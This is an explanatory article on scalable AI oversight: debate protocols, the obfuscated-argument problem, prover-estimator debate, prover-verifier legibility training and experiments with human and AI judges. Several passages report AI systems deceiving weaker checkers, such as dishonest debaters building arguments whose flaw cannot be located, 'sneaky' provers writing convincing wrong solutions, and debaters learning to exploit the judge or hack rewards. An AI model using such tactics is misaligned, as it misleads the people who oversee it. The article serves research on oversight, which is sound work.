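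The same halving explains why debate reaches PSPACE. A computation with 300 bits of memory can pass through about 10⁹⁰ states before it repeats itself. Alice states the result and what the memory contains halfway through. If the result is wrong, at least one half contains a mistake, and Bob picks that half. After 300 rounds of this, they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. The judge's work grows polynomially with the memory size, even though the computation may be exponentially long. Interactive proofs reach the same class with one prover, but they use random numbers, which debate does not. A short debate can therefore settle the outcome of a computation that nobody can shorten, provided both debaters know what happens at every stage.

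A judge may not need to read the whole transcript of a debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for every problem in PSPACE and slightly beyond, the number of places a judge has to look at can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the question's length.

Irving and colleagues describe these results only as analogies. The debaters in the theory have unlimited computing power, and the judge is an algorithm that never makes mistakes. For a first test, the researchers used as the judge a program that had learned to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels. It named the digit correctly 59.4 per cent of the time when it saw six pixels chosen at random, and 88.9 per cent when two debaters, each arguing for a different digit, took turns revealing six pixels. The debaters could leave pixels out but couldn't falsify them, so the judge always had some reliable evidence.

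### A flaw that nobody can find

Bob won the game about primes because he could always tell which half was wrong. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people in *Debate update*. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument in which an opponent in Bob's position couldn't tell which part was wrong.

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. A quick test proves that it isn't prime, but nobody has found its factors. Suppose Alice argues that it is prime. Any number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root, so she divides the range up to the square root in two and claims that neither half contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but not which. He picks one to challenge, and she divides that half in the same way. If he picks the wrong half, everything she says from then on is true. He would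 have to guess right about a thousand times in a row, and if he had a reliable way to do that, he could factor the number.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat debate, because a judge could learn that factoring is hard and that the test is well understood. They were more worried by school-style physics questions, such as how a ball on a string moves. There, a dishonest debater could pick a smaller claim that would help their answer, is probably true if the answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater would argue for this claim, then defend it in the same way. After enough repetitions, either the claim being defended is true, or the debater has collected many useful false claims that nobody has challenged.

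An honest argument can look the same to the judge, because it may also be long and depend on every part. Barnes and Christiano published two partly expanded honest arguments, and each already had 20 to 30 claims. In the final claims that the judge had to assess, the largest difference between the two sides was between near certainty and 96 per cent. This difference matters because thirty independent steps that are each 96 per cent likely are all correct only 29 per cent of the time. The judge would have to distinguish 96 per cent from 100 per cent repeatedly.

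Barnes and Christiano also explain why experts may not be able to put what they know in a form that others can check. Experts use concepts that shorten their arguments, and they often trust those concepts because of experience instead of a proof. A layperson who lacks the concepts needs a much longer argument, in which the expert may be no better than anyone else at spotting an error. Barnes and Christiano think that experts can be justifiably 90 per cent sure of many more things than they could demonstrate to a layperson in reasonable time. They expect the same of AI systems, and believe that many important decisions have no argument small or robust enough for debate to verify. They base this judgement on a small number of physics questions and have not proved it. It is still a serious objection to the hope that every sound conclusion has an argument short enough for a person to check, since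 it applies even to conclusions that human experts already hold.

### Writing everything out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoids the problem by limiting the computing power that an honest debater needs. Alice must write out her complete argument at the start, in steps that a person could judge. Bob reads all of it and points to one step, and the judge examines only that step. The honest side is then more likely to win, even if its time is limited.

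This works when a complete argument exists and a machine can write it down and read it. The 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples would qualify, but a program can check every line of it without a debate. Debate is useful when some steps require human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, in ordinary work, the author of a program would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. An expert's hunch doesn't qualify unless somebody can write out the reasons behind it.

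### Betting on the flaw

In prover–estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. Bob doesn't have to find the mistake in a flawed argument. Alice then has to pick one of the smaller claims and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. At the end, a person judges a claim simple enough to assess directly. Alice's rewards depend on how far off Bob's probabilities are.

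Suppose Alice again claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She divides the range of possible factors into ten parts and claims that each part contains no factor. Bob knows that one part must contain a factor, so he gives each claim a probability of 90 per cent. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably pick a true claim, for which Bob's estimate is wrong by only ten percentage points. If she divides that part into ten, his next estimates are wrong by about one point. She earns almost nothing from such small errors and loses the debate, although nobody has found the factor. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this against any dishonest strategy, on average, with somewhat more computing power than Alice has.

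Bob can also cast doubt on a correct argument by giving each of its parts a probability that is slightly too low. The protocol guarantees that an honest Alice wins only if she can answer every smaller question her argument raises and her argument is stable. An argument is stable with constant ρ if, whenever each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong.

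Suppose that 60 of 90 studies find that a drug works. At least 15 of those 60 have to be mistaken before the majority disappears. If each has a chance ε of being mistaken, we expect 60ε mistakes, so the chance of 15 or more is at most

60ε / 15 = 4ε,

and ρ is 4. By contrast, an argument that needs all of its thirty steps has a ρ of 30.

Mathematical proofs do badly on this measure. A proof with a million steps can be divided into halves about 20 times, and ρ is 2 at each division because the claim needs both halves. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of only 1/2²¹, or about one in two million. Bob's own errors have to be smaller than that for the outcome to be meaningful, and the computation he needs grows with the square of the precision. Checking the million steps would take less computation. The protocol suits conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence,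 as in medicine or law. If every argument for a correct conclusion is unstable, the protocol rejects the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as the safer error, since the protocol can't distinguish an unstable argument from a false one. A July 2026 version of the paper corrects a mistake in the original definition of stability that had invalidated the main theorem.

### Training models to be checkable

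Another approach is to train a model to write solutions that a weaker reader can follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained two models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems, in repeated rounds of two stages. The smaller model, the verifier, was pretrained with about a thousandth of the computing power used for the larger one.

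1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The larger model, the prover, receives one of two roles. In the helpful role it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for wrong ones that do.

The next verifier then trains on the convincing wrong solutions, so old tricks stop working. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. After one round, the sneaky prover wrote that five times 9 is 36. After three rounds, it gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. This arithmetic is correct, so a reader has to go back to the question to see that the first 5 should be a 3.

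In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these as on solutions from less heavily trained models. Another prover, which had to convince a verifier, gained only half as much accuracy, but people could judge its solutions as well as before the training. Researchers call the lost accuracy a legibility tax.

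Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that solutions a small model could check were also easier for people. The method depended on the size gap between the models. Training became unstable when the verifier was ten thousand times smaller than the prover, and the solutions were hard to read when the two were the same size. The test of the sneaky solutions on people had design flaws, and the evidence comes from a single set of problems, all with known answers and solutions that a schoolchild could follow. The experiment therefore shows that training can stop a model from obscuring a short explanation, but not that training can help a model find one for a result that may have none.

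Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility from explainability. A legible solution lets a reader check whether the answer is right, however the model found it, while an explanation of the model describes how it reached the answer, right or wrong. They suggested that the legibility tax may be smaller if one model solves the problem and another writes up the solution. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) develops this idea by training a solver for accuracy, then training a "translator" to rewrite its solutions for a weaker checker. A sneaky version of the translator receives the solver's work and the right answer, and has to write a clear, detailed solution that ends with a wrong answer, so clear writing alone is a poor sign of correctness. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) adds that a chain of reasoning can be coherent from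 sentence to sentence and still skip a crucial step that only a strong model can fill in.

### What happened when people judged

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the mixed results of early experiments on debate. Short debates in 2022 didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. Debate did help in 2023, when the debaters could quote from a story the judge couldn't see. When nothing was hidden from them, AI judges often did just as well by answering directly.

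Carro and colleagues tested debate on 507 people. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological subjects. Two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. For comparison, other participants questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for one statement whether or not it was true. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the general subject.

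| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, judged alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a group discussion | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from debate alone and from the weighted vote were statistically significant. The group discussion added nothing to what its members had already learned from the debate. People who judged a debate alone did only slightly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. However, among everyone who judged alone or later joined a discussion, those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75 per cent of the time, but they made up little more than a quarter of the total.

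AI judges were less reliable. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85 to 90 per cent, but lowered that of a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, from 72 to 48 per cent. In other tests, Carro and colleagues gave some AI judges false beliefs and had panels of judges discuss each debate. In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges in the minority gave up correct answers about twice as often as wrong ones. In panels of different models, the reverse was true. Carro and colleagues suggest that this could challenge the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but acknowledge that the judges with false beliefs may have held them more firmly.

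Another study of human judges, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), asked participants to explain their verdicts. Those who relied on physical or material evidence tended to be right more often, but the sample was small and some cases were easier than others. If the pattern holds, debate works best when an argument ends in something a judge can inspect, such as a library's version number.

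Researchers have also begun to use debate for its original purpose, as a source of rewards in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Carro et al., 2026) describes its results as the first evidence that debate training makes models less likely to earn high scores by exploiting scoring mistakes, compared with training on an AI judge's ratings without a debate. In other work from 2026, debate training made a model better at mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

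Debaters who must defend an assigned side have an incentive to mislead. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) removes that incentive by selecting questions on which two expert models already disagree and asking the models to work out the truth together in front of a weaker judge. But if both experts make the same mistake, they don't disagree, so the question never reaches the judge.

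None of these experiments had a judge as far behind the debaters as a layperson would be behind a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes the closest evidence, a 2025 study by Joshua Engels and colleagues. The study compared four kinds of contest between an overseer and a stronger system, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. For a given difference in strength, the overseer succeeded most often in debate, but its success rate fell in all four contests as the other system became stronger.
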